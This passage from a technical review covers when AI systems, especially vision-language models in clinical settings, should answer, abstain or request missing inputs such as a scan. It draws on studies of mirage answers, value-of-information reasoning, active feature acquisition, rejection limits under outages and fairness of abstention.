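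GPT-5.5 judged each reply using the question and a short caption of the image the model had seen. A reply to an invalid image counted as a mirage unless it flagged the problem or described what the wrong image actually showed. Two people then labelled 420 replies without knowing GPT-5.5's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements.

The judge flagged 95.7% of the responses that people labeled as mirages, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its mirage verdicts. Agreement was 0.628 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The published mirage rates are therefore probably too high, but the improvement holds under the human labels. By those labels, seed 0 cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 39.4% to 11.8%, a 70% reduction, compared with 69% by the judge's verdicts.

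The researchers had already used 712 of the 1,000 test questions in earlier development work. On the other 288, the mirage rate also fell in all 15 configurations. A more serious limitation is that the invalid test images were of the same three kinds as those in training. On MMStar, an outside benchmark for which the researchers built invalid images differently, one trained model's mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

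Blurring is a kind of damage that the training did not include. When the researchers heavily blurred valid images, the original model declined 27% of them, answered 23% correctly and got about half wrong. The trained model declined 63%, answered 17% correctly and got about 20% wrong. At c = 0.2, its expected loss was roughly 0.32, compared with 0.55 for the original.

### Detectors compared with training

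A detector needs no change to the vision-language model. For example, a gate can use SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text, to block any question that scores too low with its image. Another detector, a probe, reads the vision-language model's internal activity before the model answers.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gates were about as good as training at stopping mirages. On the development set, the SigLIP gate left 6.0% mirages with 25.8% false abstention, the best probe left 5.4% with 38.2% false abstention, and the trained model (seed 2) left 6.0% with 29.2% false abstention. The trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly, at 45.4% compared with 38.4% for the SigLIP gate and 40.2% for the probe. Without a gate or training, the model answered 55.2% correctly.

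Some of the trained model's advantage probably comes from more accurate answers rather than from declining. Fine-tuning on valid images alone raised accuracy by about 7 points, but the gated systems used the original model's answers. Adding a gate to a model fine-tuned this way would make the comparison fairer, although that model would produce a mirage for almost every invalid image the gate let through.

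A gate's results depend on the model behind it, because the model can still produce a mirage for any invalid image the gate lets through. Ahmed and colleagues compared the SigLIP gate with training at equal rates of false abstention in 13 configurations. Training left clearly fewer mirages in nine, the gate left clearly fewer in one, and neither was clearly better in the other three. InternVL3.5-8B originally produced mirages for 76.0% of invalid images. The gate reduced this to 32.5% and training reduced it to 16.5%, both at 2.6% false abstention. Like the trained models, the gate had the most trouble with wrong images from the same field.

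### Better answers or better refusals?

Comparing systems that answer different numbers of questions can be misleading, and so can comparing systems that give different answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects for text-only models. At a fixed answer rate,

selective risk = (original errors − net errors corrected − errors withheld) / answers given

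Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If a method withholds 20 of its answers, 15 of them wrong, 25 errors remain among the other 80, a selective risk of 31%. If training also corrects five of those errors, the risk falls to 25%, although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards a model for correct answers, penalises it for wrong ones, and scores abstaining in between. They compared it with a simpler method, which withholds the original model's answer whenever several sampled replies differ too much in meaning. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the simpler method. TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers.

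Zhang and colleagues' method, TAPS, trains a model only to answer accurately, then uses a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. With a probe as the score, TAPS had an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same answer rate, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other training methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from one reasoning model. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse on average.

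TAPS is also easier to adjust, because changing the threshold changes the answer rate. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, corresponding to rejection costs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Under Chow's rule, the confidence required for an answer would fall from 75% to 25% across this range, but TruthRL's answer rate moved by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. The experiments had no images, so they don't show whether a confidence score would detect a wrong scan.

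### Limiting the correct answers lost

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, starts from a hospital's likely worry about an update, which is that questions the model used to get right will now go unanswered. The proposed method, ReFrain, limits such losses directly. It leaves the model unchanged and works in three steps:

1. A probe reads the model's scores for every possible first token of its reply and rates how answerable the question is.
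2. On a separate set of answerable questions, the program finds the highest threshold that loses no more than a set number of correct answers.
3. If a new question scores below the threshold, the program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Otherwise the answer stands.

ReFrain can therefore discard a correct answer, but it can't replace one with a wrong answer or correct an error. If the limit is zero, the threshold is no higher than the lowest score of any correct answer in 183 groups of calibration images. By the counting argument of conformal prediction, the chance that ReFrain will discard a correct answer in a new group from the same source is at most 1/184, or 0.54%.

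Zhang compared methods on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B already trained for the task, with 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable multiple-choice questions. A question was unanswerable if its correct option was missing, its options did not fit or it had the wrong image. One of the methods, *CLIP-UP*, gives the model an extra signal of how well the image matches the text, and was combined here with further training.

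| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 55% | – | – |
| ReFrain, limit 0 | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit 0.5% | 74% | 8 | 0 |
| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92% | 298 | 0 |
| *CLIP-UP* with further training | 65% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87% | 140 | 33 |

Overall accuracy would hide much of this loss. *CLIP-UP* lost 62 correct answers on answerable questions but gained 41, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points. Users can mix random noise into its signal to preserve more accuracy, at the expense of fewer correct refusals. With the full signal and no further training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of correct refusals rose from 7% to 80%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66% to 60%. With 70% of the signal, the refusal rate was 69% and accuracy was 62%.

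ReFrain is weaker than ordinary abstention training when questions are paired with the wrong images. With the 0.5% limit, it declined 68% of these questions, compared with 83% for ordinary training. On a new set of science diagrams, the figures were 34% and 49%. Across all kinds of unanswerable questions in that set, ReFrain declined 66% and ordinary training 71%. ReFrain lost no correct answers there, while ordinary training lost four and corrected five errors. The main comparison rests on one small model trained once, and every question included "none of the above" as an option, which a doctor's question would not include.

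A limit on lost answers also differs from Chow's rule because it does not depend on the rejection cost or on how many questions are unanswerable. Moving from the 0.5% limit to the default threshold loses another 290 correct answers, about 5% of the answerable questions, and refuses another 18% of the unanswerable ones. At a rejection cost of c = 0.2, each lost answer adds 0.2 to the total penalty, and each extra refusal of an unanswerable question reduces it by 0.8. The default threshold is therefore better when more than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the veto also removes some wrong answers to answerable questions.

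### When does training pay?

Ahmed and colleagues do not calculate how common invalid images must be for TIDE to be worthwhile. The estimate below is new and uses their averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training cuts mirages from 45.0% to 9.4% of invalid images, a fall of 35.6 points. It also raises false abstention from 2.6% to 14.8% of valid images, a rise of 12.2 points.

Suppose c = 0.2, every mirage is an error, and every added false abstention replaces a correct answer. Turning a mirage into a refusal then saves 0.8, and each false abstention adds 0.2. If q is the share of images that are invalid, training breaks even when

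q × 0.356 × 0.8 = (1 − q) × 0.122 × 0.2

which gives q = 7.9%. Training pays once about 8% of images are invalid. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even share of invalid images |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| c = 0.1 | 4% |
| c = 0.4 | 19% |
| A third of mirages give the right answer by luck | 13% |
| Half of mirages give the right answer by luck | 19% |
| 10% of the added false abstentions replace wrong answers | 4% |
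| 20% or more of them replace wrong answers | 0% |

Mirages that happen to be right raise the figure because replacing them with refusals reduces the loss by less. If 80% of mirages were right, answering and declining would have the same expected loss, and training could not make up for the loss from its false abstentions. When five larger models answered the questions from these ten fields without images, they were right about a third of the time on average, with rates ranging from 6% to 61% by field.

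The 8% estimate falls if some of the declined answers would have been wrong. At c = 0.2, declining adds no expected loss if a fifth of them would have been wrong. The real share was probably much higher on this benchmark, since the original model was right on only 47.0% of valid images. In the development set, training on all four kinds of image led to 22.2% false abstention, but accuracy was only 4.4 points lower than after training on valid images alone. This suggests that most of the declined answers would have been wrong, in which case training reduces expected loss even if every image is valid. However, a model this inaccurate should always abstain at c = 0.2, because its expected loss on valid images is about 0.39 even after training, compared with 0.2 for always abstaining. The 8% estimate is more relevant to a model that is usually right.

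The break-even point also depends on the training run. It is 0.7% for seed 0 and 12.5% for seed 2. Adjusting the model after training can shift it just as much. On the development set, limiting seed 2's false abstention to 5% lowers its break-even point from 15% to about 2.5%.

All these figures assume that a third of the invalid images are black. If the clinic already has a simple check for black images, only the improvement on wrong images counts in favor of training. The break-even share is then about 15% if the wrong images come equally from the same field and other fields, and 19% if they all come from the same field. By the higher of the two estimates cited earlier, hospitals misfile 0.075% of radiographs. At that rate, and with the average improvement on wrong images from the same field, training would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than about four false abstentions per 10,000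 valid scans. The smallest increase in the four runs was about 90.

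## When should a system ask for the missing input?

When a scan fails to upload, Chow's rule lets the clinic's assistant either answer from the notes or abstain. Often the assistant can also ask the doctor to send the scan again, then answer or abstain once it knows whether the scan has arrived. Asking takes the doctor's time, and the scan may still not arrive.

Let L₀ be the expected loss of the better option without the scan, and L₁ the average expected loss of the better option with it. The value of information is the difference:

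V = L₀ − L₁

By the convexity result, V is never negative if the posteriors are correct. Let k be the cost of asking, on the same scale as the other losses, and r the chance that the scan arrives. If it arrives, the assistant can expect a loss of L₁. If it doesn't, the assistant falls back on L₀. The expected loss of asking is therefore

k + r × L₁ + (1 − r) × L₀ = L₀ + k − rV

The expected loss from asking is below L₀ when k < rV. So the assistant should ask when the penalty for asking is less than the chance of getting the input times its value. Otherwise, it should follow Chow's rule as before. The derivation assumes that a failed request reveals nothing about the patient.

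For the patient with the cough, the numbers are as follows. The last column assumes an 80% chance that the scan arrives.

| Rejection cost c | Best choice without the scan | Expected loss | Expected loss with the scan | Value of the scan | Ask if asking costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | abstain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | never ask |
| 0.2 | abstain | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.35 | answer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

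An input has value only if it might change the decision, which is why the scan has no value at c = 0.05. At c = 0.35, the assistant answers "no pneumonia" without the scan, and only a shadow on the scan would change that answer. A quarter of these patients have a shadow, and changing the answer for them cuts their expected loss from 0.9 to 0.1, so the scan reduces the expected loss by an average of 0.2 per patient.

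### Why low confidence is a poor reason to ask

A system that asks for the missing input whenever it would otherwise abstain can ask too little or too much. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) gives an example of such a system, a classifier that recommends further medical tests whenever it is less than 80% confident in a diagnosis.

In the earlier group with a 10% probability of pneumonia, the assistant's confidence is high enough to answer without a scan at c = 0.2. But the scan lowers the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.065, so the assistant should still ask for it if the penalty for asking is less than 0.035 and the scan is sure to arrive. If a patient has a 30% probability of pneumonia and old scars that would make any scan unreadable, the assistant's 70% confidence is too low to answer, but a scan would not reduce the expected loss, so the assistant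 should abstain without asking for one.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared the two approaches with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In their method, the language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, predicts the replies to several candidate questions, and re-estimates the probabilities after each reply. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question is worth asking. This matched or beat the best tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. The thresholds needed new tuning for every task and penalty. In the guessing games, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, and a fixed confidence threshold does not adjust for that difference.

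The method depends on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, so imputation can cause a second problem here. If an assistant fills in a clear scan and treats it as real, it in effect assumes that the true scan would be clear, so it calculates the scan's value as zero and never asks for it. An assistant that averages over the plausible scans assigns a probability of one quarter to a shadow and calculates the value correctly.

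Asking can also be unnecessary when the user will correct a mistake anyway. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this possibility when it estimates the value of acting first. In a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could correct it with little effort, it often calculated that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The case for acting first is much weaker in the clinic, where nobody may notice a missed pneumonia in time to correct it.

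Both methods do their calculations while the assistant is in use. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains assistants to ask questions without requiring more effort than users choose to spend.

### Choosing what to obtain next

If several inputs are missing, the system has to choose which to obtain first, and the result may affect what it should obtain next. This problem is called active feature acquisition. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe its solution as a recursion. Written in terms of losses, it is

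J(x) = min( L(x), minₐ [ kₐ + average of J(x, a) ] )

Here x is everything the system has observed so far, L(x) is the expected loss of the best final decision given x, and kₐ is the cost of input a. The average is over the possible values of a. The system stops if L(x) is the smaller term and otherwise obtains the input that gives the lowest total. In the survey, stopping means giving an answer, but L(x) can also include Chow's option to abstain.

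Exact planning becomes impossible with dozens of separate measurements, so many methods look only one step ahead. They replace J on the right-hand side with L, as if the system had to stop after the next input. This approximation fails when two inputs are useful only together.

Suppose another hospital sends the scan as an encrypted file and the password in a separate message, and neither arrives. Each request costs 0.03, and c = 0.2. Neither the file nor the password alone would change any decision, so a system that looks only one step ahead values each at zero and asks for neither, even though together they are worth 0.1 and cost 0.06. The order of the requests can also matter. If the file is sure to arrive but the password has only a 50% chance, the system should ask for the password first. It then makes 1.5 requests on average, which cost 0.045, for an expected gain of 0.05. If it asked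 for the file first, it would always make both requests, and their cost of 0.06 would exceed the expected gain.

A common one-step method picks the input that gives the most information about the answer, measured in bits. Aronsson and colleagues note that this method often performs well, but the number of bits doesn't measure an input's value. For the patient with the cough, the scan gives 0.41 bits at any rejection cost c, yet it has no value at c = 0.05.

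Mohapatra, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Inference through Adaptive Acquisition and Sequential Fusion*, apply sequential choice to whole modalities that the system already has but has not yet processed, so each additional modality adds computing time. After each modality, a controller either picks the next one or stops. On six datasets, the F1 score was on average 3.2% higher than that of the most accurate competing method, with 61.4% less computation. With 10–40% of modalities missing, the system matched or beat the best competing method in 21 of 24 conditions. However, it chooses only among the modalities present and always gives an answer.

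*Budgeted Classification with Rejection* (2022) describes a design with all three actions. At each stage, the classifier answers if it is confident enough and otherwise obtains more features. It can reject a case only at the end, so it obtains every feature even for a case that more features won't help, which the three-action rule would have rejected at the start.

### Learning what to ask for from incomplete records

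A system usually learns from past cases which inputs to ask for, but those cases may also have missing inputs. *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that these gaps can lead the system to ask for the wrong input.

In the simplest version of the example, the answer is yes or no with equal probability. One input, a pointer, shows which of two other inputs holds the answer. Each of these three inputs uses one unit of a two-unit budget. A fourth input, the shortcut, agrees with the answer 75% of the time and uses both units. The best plan is to obtain the pointer and then the input it indicates, which always gives the right answer. A system that looks only one step ahead never starts with the pointer, because the pointer alone gives 50% accuracy, no better than chance. It ends up with 75% accuracy.

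A system that plans two steps ahead will find the best plan if its training cases are complete. Suppose instead that the input the pointer indicates is missing from a share p of them. In those cases the pointer leads only to a guess, so its apparent accuracy is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2

Once p exceeds one half, this falls below 75% and the system learns to take the shortcut. More training data of the same kind would not help. The system would still take the shortcut in use, even when it could obtain any input it asked for. The clinic's assistant could make the same mistake if its records rarely contained both the encrypted file and the password.

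One remedy is to learn the plan only from complete cases. This is correct but wasteful. With ten inputs, each missing at random 60% of the time, only about one case in 9,500 is complete. Another remedy is to fill in the gaps in the training data with a generative model. The amount of data required then depends on how many inputs the system may obtain per case, not on how many exist. Unlike the uses of imputation above, this one uses the filled-in values only to learn which inputs to request. The system still receives the real input before it answers.

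Rezvan and colleagues tested six methods on eight datasets with 70% of the training values missing at random. On average, one of the methods that look a single step ahead lost only 0.2 points out of 100. The three methods that lost the most, between 6 and 9 points, all plan further ahead. Filling in the missing values recovered part of the loss in many cases but increased it in some. The proofs assume that values go missing at random, which is a poor assumption for hospital records because doctors order tests for the patients who seem to need them.

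### Paying for genetic data beside an image

Biologists can identify many insects from a photograph, but some species look so alike that only genetic data can tell them apart. Collecting that data costs money and often means capturing or killing the insect. In *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for 516 insect species that decides for each specimen whether genetic data is needed.

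One network scores each candidate species from the image, another does so from the genetic sequence, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. Before anyone collects a sequence, the image network also predicts the genetic network's scores. Conformal prediction, applied to held-out specimens, gives a margin of error for these predictions. The program then works out the worst case for its current answer by subtracting the margin from the leading species' score and adding it to all the others. If the leading species still has the highest score, the program skips the genetic data.

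With the margins set at the 95% level, the classifier identified 40.26% of specimens from the image alone. Its balanced accuracy, which counts every species equally, was 97.32%, compared with 97.57% when it always used the genetic data and 79.06% for a similar network that used only images.

By a rough estimate from these figures, collecting genetic data for the skipped specimens as well would have raised accuracy by 0.25 points and avoided about 0.6 errors per 100 extra sequences. For the remaining specimens, it avoided about 31 errors per 100 sequences, so the program evidently separated the two groups well.

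It considers only whether the sequence could change the answer, however, not whether the sequence is worth obtaining. Its recommendation is therefore the same for a laboratory that can sequence an insect very cheaply and for one that would have to kill a member of an endangered species. Users can adjust it only indirectly, through the confidence level. At 90% confidence, it identified 59.20% of specimens from the image alone and lost about half a point of accuracy.

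The experiment also shows that V can be negative for a real classifier. The genetic network alone reached 98.16%, slightly more than the two networks together. *Cohort-Based Active Modality Acquisition* (2025), which studies how to share a limited budget for extra modalities among many cases, reports the same problem. In some tasks, a simple model without the extra modality did better than a more complex model with it, and the analysis excluded those tasks. Because a clinic can't exclude such tasks, it should measure the value of an input on held-out cases before paying for it.

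### Do vision-language models ask?

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProactiveBench*, tested whether 22 vision-language models ask for help when an image is not good enough. The benchmark has seven settings:

- blocks hide an object
- something blocks the view in a video
- an object faces the wrong way
- the image quality is poor
- a sketch has too few strokes
- a video frame comes too early or too late to show what is happening
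- a photograph shows too little of its subject.

In the main test, the model's options were four possible answers, "I do not know", and one or more requests, such as moving the blocks. After a valid request, it received a new image and could choose again. The attempt ended in failure if the model answered wrongly, abstained, or used up its permitted requests.

Many of the original images were clear enough to answer from, so De Min and colleagues removed every question that the models had answered correctly from the first image at least 25% of the time. This cut the set from 17,909 questions to 7,557 and lowered average accuracy on the first image from 32.5% to 6.4%.

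On the remaining questions, the models reached the right answer 17.5% of the time on average, including any help they asked for. When given the clear image at the start, they were right 79.8% of the time. For objects behind blocks, the figures were 8.2% and 98.3%. The filter keeps the questions that these same models had failed, so the gap looks larger than it would be on ordinary images. But the models could clearly recognise the objects, and they could have got nearly all the help they needed by asking.

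The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 34.0%. GPT-5.2 averaged 24.8% and made 0.2 requests per question. It made almost no requests when blocks hid the object, and got all of those questions wrong. Larger models were not consistently better. The 1-billion-parameter InternVL3 made 0.7 requests per question and scored 27.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter version made 0.3 and scored 12.7%.

To find out why some models made more requests, De Min and colleagues replaced the valid requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. The larger InternVL3 model then chose requests 90% less often. Several models that had chosen requests frequently continued to do so, and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna's share of requests rose from 37% to 49%. These models made more requests because they were biased against abstaining, not because they could identify what would help. A high request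 rate is therefore not evidence that a model can estimate the value of an input.

Hints had little effect on accuracy. For instance, telling the models that moving the object in front might reveal what was behind it added 1.9 requests per question but raised accuracy by only 8.3 points, to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the models kept making requests until they had none left, even if a clear image had already appeared. Showing them the earlier conversation also led to more requests and lowered accuracy by 7 points. When the models had to reply in their own words, without a list of options, the best one made a valid request in only 10.7% of its replies.

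Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, worked much better. De Min and colleagues trained two small models only on sketches and photographs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a valid request. When a valid request earned 0.75, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy over all seven settings rose from 11.0% to 38.6%, and it made 1.2 requests per question. The model also improved in settings it was not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 12.4% to 55.6% on the videos with badly timed frames. On objects behind blocks it rose only from 0% to 13.6%, although the model identified all of them from a clear view.

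This reward scheme amounts to Chow's rule with a request in place of an abstention. A model with confidence p earns p on average by answering, so it does better to ask whenever p is below the reward for asking, which corresponds to 1 − c. When that reward was 1.0, an answer could never earn more than a request, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 15.1 requests per question and answered fewer questions correctly. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, reached 40.7% at this setting with 3.7 requests. The reward for asking also doesn't depend on how much the next image would reveal, so the training teaches a confidence threshold, with the weaknesses described above. To teach the three-action rule, developers would have to penalize each request, let the model continue with the image it gets, and give partial credit for abstaining.

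Javadov and colleagues found that models also seldom flagged their input as insufficient on film questions. Among questions where the missing input later changed the model's answer, the median rate of flagging was 13.9% for film and 58.6% for driving, where some camera views were missing. The prompt included a line telling models that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this line raised the median rate at which two models predicted a change on the film questions from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual rate of change.

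### When asking is useless

If nobody can supply the input, r is zero and the request isn't worth making, however valuable the input would be. For example, NASA's engineers had no way to get a working inclinometer on Mars. Repeating a request is often pointless too. Ji and Carin (2006), in *Cost-Sensitive Feature Acquisition and Classification*, point out that repeating a measurement usually gives nearly the same result, so the system uses more resources but gains little information. Resending a scan makes sense if the upload failed, but not if the scan is blurred because the patient moved.

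Even then, it may be worth asking *why* the input is missing. In the earlier example, a server fault left the probability of pneumonia at 30%, while breathlessness raised it to 63%. If both causes are equally likely and c = 0.35, an assistant that doesn't know the cause abstains, at a loss of 0.35. If the doctor can identify the cause, the assistant answers "no pneumonia" after a server fault, at an expected loss of 0.3, and abstains after breathlessness. The average loss is then 0.325, so the doctor's reply reduces the expected loss by 0.025, even without the scan.

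Asking is also useless if the user can't judge the matter. Suppose the assistant suspects that a scan belongs to another patient and asks the doctor to confirm it. A doctor who only glances at the file name will say yes whether or not the suspicion is correct, so the reply changes no probabilities and has zero value. It may do harm if the assistant treats it as a real check. Asking the doctor to compare the scan with one of the patient's earlier scans would be more useful, because the reply would depend on whose scan it is.

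Finally, the system may not have time to wait. Delay adds to the expected loss, and for the patient with the cough at c = 0.2, with an 80% chance of getting the scan, asking is not worthwhile if the delay adds more than 0.08. Li and Oliva (2024), in *Towards Cost Sensitive Decision Making*, distinguish between obtaining inputs one at a time, which avoids unnecessary ones, and obtaining a batch at once, which is better in an emergency or when the patient's condition is changing quickly. Suppose the encrypted file and its password are both sure to arrive, each request adds 0.03 to the expected loss, and each round of waiting adds another 0.03. Asking for one and then the other adds 0.12, more than the 0.1 that the scan is worth. Asking for both together adds 0.09, so the assistant should send both requests at once.

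## What does abstaining cost in use, and can a model act on that cost?

When nobody can supply the missing scan in time, the assistant has to answer or abstain. Under Chow's rule, this choice depends on a rejection cost c that is known in advance and the same for every case. In a clinic, however, c depends on what happens after the assistant abstains.

### What follows an abstention

A person often takes over a rejected case, and the rejection cost c is then the cost of their time plus the expected loss from their mistakes. Suppose a doctor's time adds 0.05 per case. If the doctor can examine the patient with the cough and is wrong 15% of the time, c is 0.2. But if the doctor works remotely and has only the notes, the chance of error is at least 30%, so c is at least 0.35. The assistant should then answer, because answering has an expected loss of 0.3. Handing the case to someone who lacks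 the same input takes up their time without preventing any errors.

Cases with missing inputs are harder to hand over to a person than ordinary doubtful cases. A radiologist may easily interpret a faint shadow that the assistant can't classify reliably, but can't interpret a scan that never arrived. Chow's rule can allow for this if c, the loss for abstaining, depends on the mask of missing inputs, because its proof compares the losses from answering and abstaining separately for each case.

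Abstaining can also cause a delay, and the loss from a delay depends on the true answer. Suppose a day's wait has a loss of 0.5 for a patient with pneumonia and 0.02 for anyone else. Abstaining then has an expected loss of 0.164 for a patient with a 30% probability of pneumonia, and 0.068 for one with a 10% probability. If nobody ever takes over, the patient goes untreated, so abstaining has the same expected loss as answering "no pneumonia", which is 0.3 for the first patient.

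### When many inputs fail at once

Suppose a clinic's assistant handles 1,000 cases a day and normally rejects 5% of them. The clinic's reviewers can handle 100 cases a day, so they can easily review the usual 50 rejections. One day a server fault removes the scans from 400 cases, and the assistant rejects 90% of these. It also rejects 5% of the other 600, which makes 360 + 30 = 390 rejections. The reviewers take 100, and 290 patients are still waiting at the end of the day.

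At a loss of c = 0.2 per rejection, the 390 rejections should have a total loss of 78. But if the 290 that involve a day's wait each have a loss of 0.4, the true total is 100 × 0.2 + 290 × 0.4 = 136.

Now suppose the clinic limits rejections to 100 a day, and the assistant's answer would be wrong for 30% of the 360 cases without a scan and 40% of the other 30. The reviewers take all of the other 30, plus 70 of the cases without a scan. The assistant answers the remaining 290 and makes 87 errors on average, so the total loss is 20 for the rejections plus 87 for the errors, or 107.

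Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that a limit on abstentions and a cost per abstention lead to the same kind of strategy, but only the limit adapts to the outage. The limit has no effect on an ordinary day, but during the outage it raises the effective rejection cost from 0.2 to 0.3, which is the risk of the cases at the cut-off. No fixed cost c suits both days. At 0.2, the assistant sends the reviewers more cases than they can handle during an outage, and above 0.3, it answers doubtful cases on ordinary days, when the reviewers have time for them.

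The limit helps only if waiting is worse than a doubtful answer. If the server will be working again tomorrow and waiting has a loss of only 0.25, letting the 290 patients wait brings the total loss to 92.5, lower than 107.

The clinic also has to apply the limit to the actual queue. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which sets the cut-off in advance from the confidence scores of held-out cases. A cut-off that rejects 10% of cases on ordinary days would reject at least 390 during the outage. The clinic should instead count rejections as they come in and raise the effective cost of rejection as the queue fills.

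This problem is easy to miss in average figures. If such an outage happens one day in fifty, the assistant rejects about 57 cases a day on average, so a capacity of 100 looks ample. It would be ample if the same failures happened separately, at eight missing scans a day.

### A car with obscured cameras

When a model abstains, a clinic can at least make the patient wait, but a car at motorway speed keeps moving, so it has no neutral action.

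NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Such an analysis can be the basis for a recall, according to TTNews, a transport trade publication. NHTSA (2026) estimated that 3.2 million vehicles had the software. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

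Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions. In each, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had begun dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. Cars without radar therefore have no other kind of sensor to use when glare or fog degrades the cameras' view of the road.

In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asked whether the car brakes or steers at or before disengagement.

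The cost of abstaining depends largely on how much time the driver has to take over. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the software will hit a stopped car in the fog if it carries on. A driver with ten seconds' warning avoids 95% of such crashes, and a driver with one second's warning avoids 20%. If a crash has a loss of 1, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.02. Handing over early reduces this to 0.001, but handing over late only reduces it to 0.016. The software's posterior is the same in both cases.

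Braking gently while alerting the driver may be better than either a late handover or carrying on, although it adds some risk from the traffic behind. A system can use the general form of Chow's rule to choose among these actions if designers estimate the loss from each one in each situation. The rule can't make up for slow detection, because an early handover, which has the lowest loss, is possible only in the first few seconds.

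NHTSA is still investigating whether Tesla's system is defective. It gave the company until 23 September to finish answering eight of its questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Who gets no answer

Abstaining can lower the overall error rate while widening the gap between groups. Lenders and colleagues describe the concern that abstaining may reduce errors only for majority groups. They cite Jones and colleagues, who showed that some groups can be worse off even when a reject option improves overall accuracy.

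Abstaining can open a gap in error rates between two groups if the system handles missing inputs badly for one of them. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them without a scan. The assistant is right for 95% of the patients with a scan and 60% of those without one, so its error rate is 12% at both hospitals if it answers everyone. At the first hospital, its confidence is correctly 60% when the scan is missing, so at c = 0.2 it abstains for those patients and its selective risk falls to 5%. At the second, the software fills in a clear scan for those patients, so the assistant's confidence is 90% and it answers everyone. Its error rate there stays at 12%, which is 7 percentage points higher than at the first hospital.

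Even with correct posteriors, a group that is missing more inputs gets fewer answers. In the Danish stroke study, older patients were more likely to have blurred scans. Suppose scans are missing for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and every patient has notes like those of the patient with the cough. At c = 0.2, selective risk is 10% in both groups, but the assistant abstains four times as often for older patients.

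Whether this is worse for them than a forced answer depends on what follows the abstention:

| | Expected loss, younger | Expected loss, older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everyone | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Abstaining without a scan, at a true cost of 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Abstaining without a scan, at a true cost of 0.4 | 0.115 | 0.16 | 0.045 |

Abstaining halves the gap if a reviewer is available, but widens it by half if the queue is full and the patient has to wait a day. Selective risk is 10% in both cases, so a hospital that reports only selective risk will miss the difference. It also needs to record the answer rate for each group and what happened to the patients who got no answer.

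Lenders and colleagues designed a classifier, IFAC, that rejects predictions for unfairness as well as uncertainty. It first looks for suspicious patterns, such as predicting a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with one. For a person in such a subgroup, it then compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured group. If the prediction still looks unfair and the classifier is confident, IFAC sends the case to a human reviewer with an explanation.

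IFAC reverses a prediction that looks unfair if the classifier is not confident in it. Lenders and colleagues reason that such predictions are probably wrong. But with two possible answers and a correct posterior, the more probable answer is right at least half the time, so reversing it would add errors. Reversal makes sense only if something, such as biased training labels, has distorted the posterior.

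### Stating the cost in the prompt

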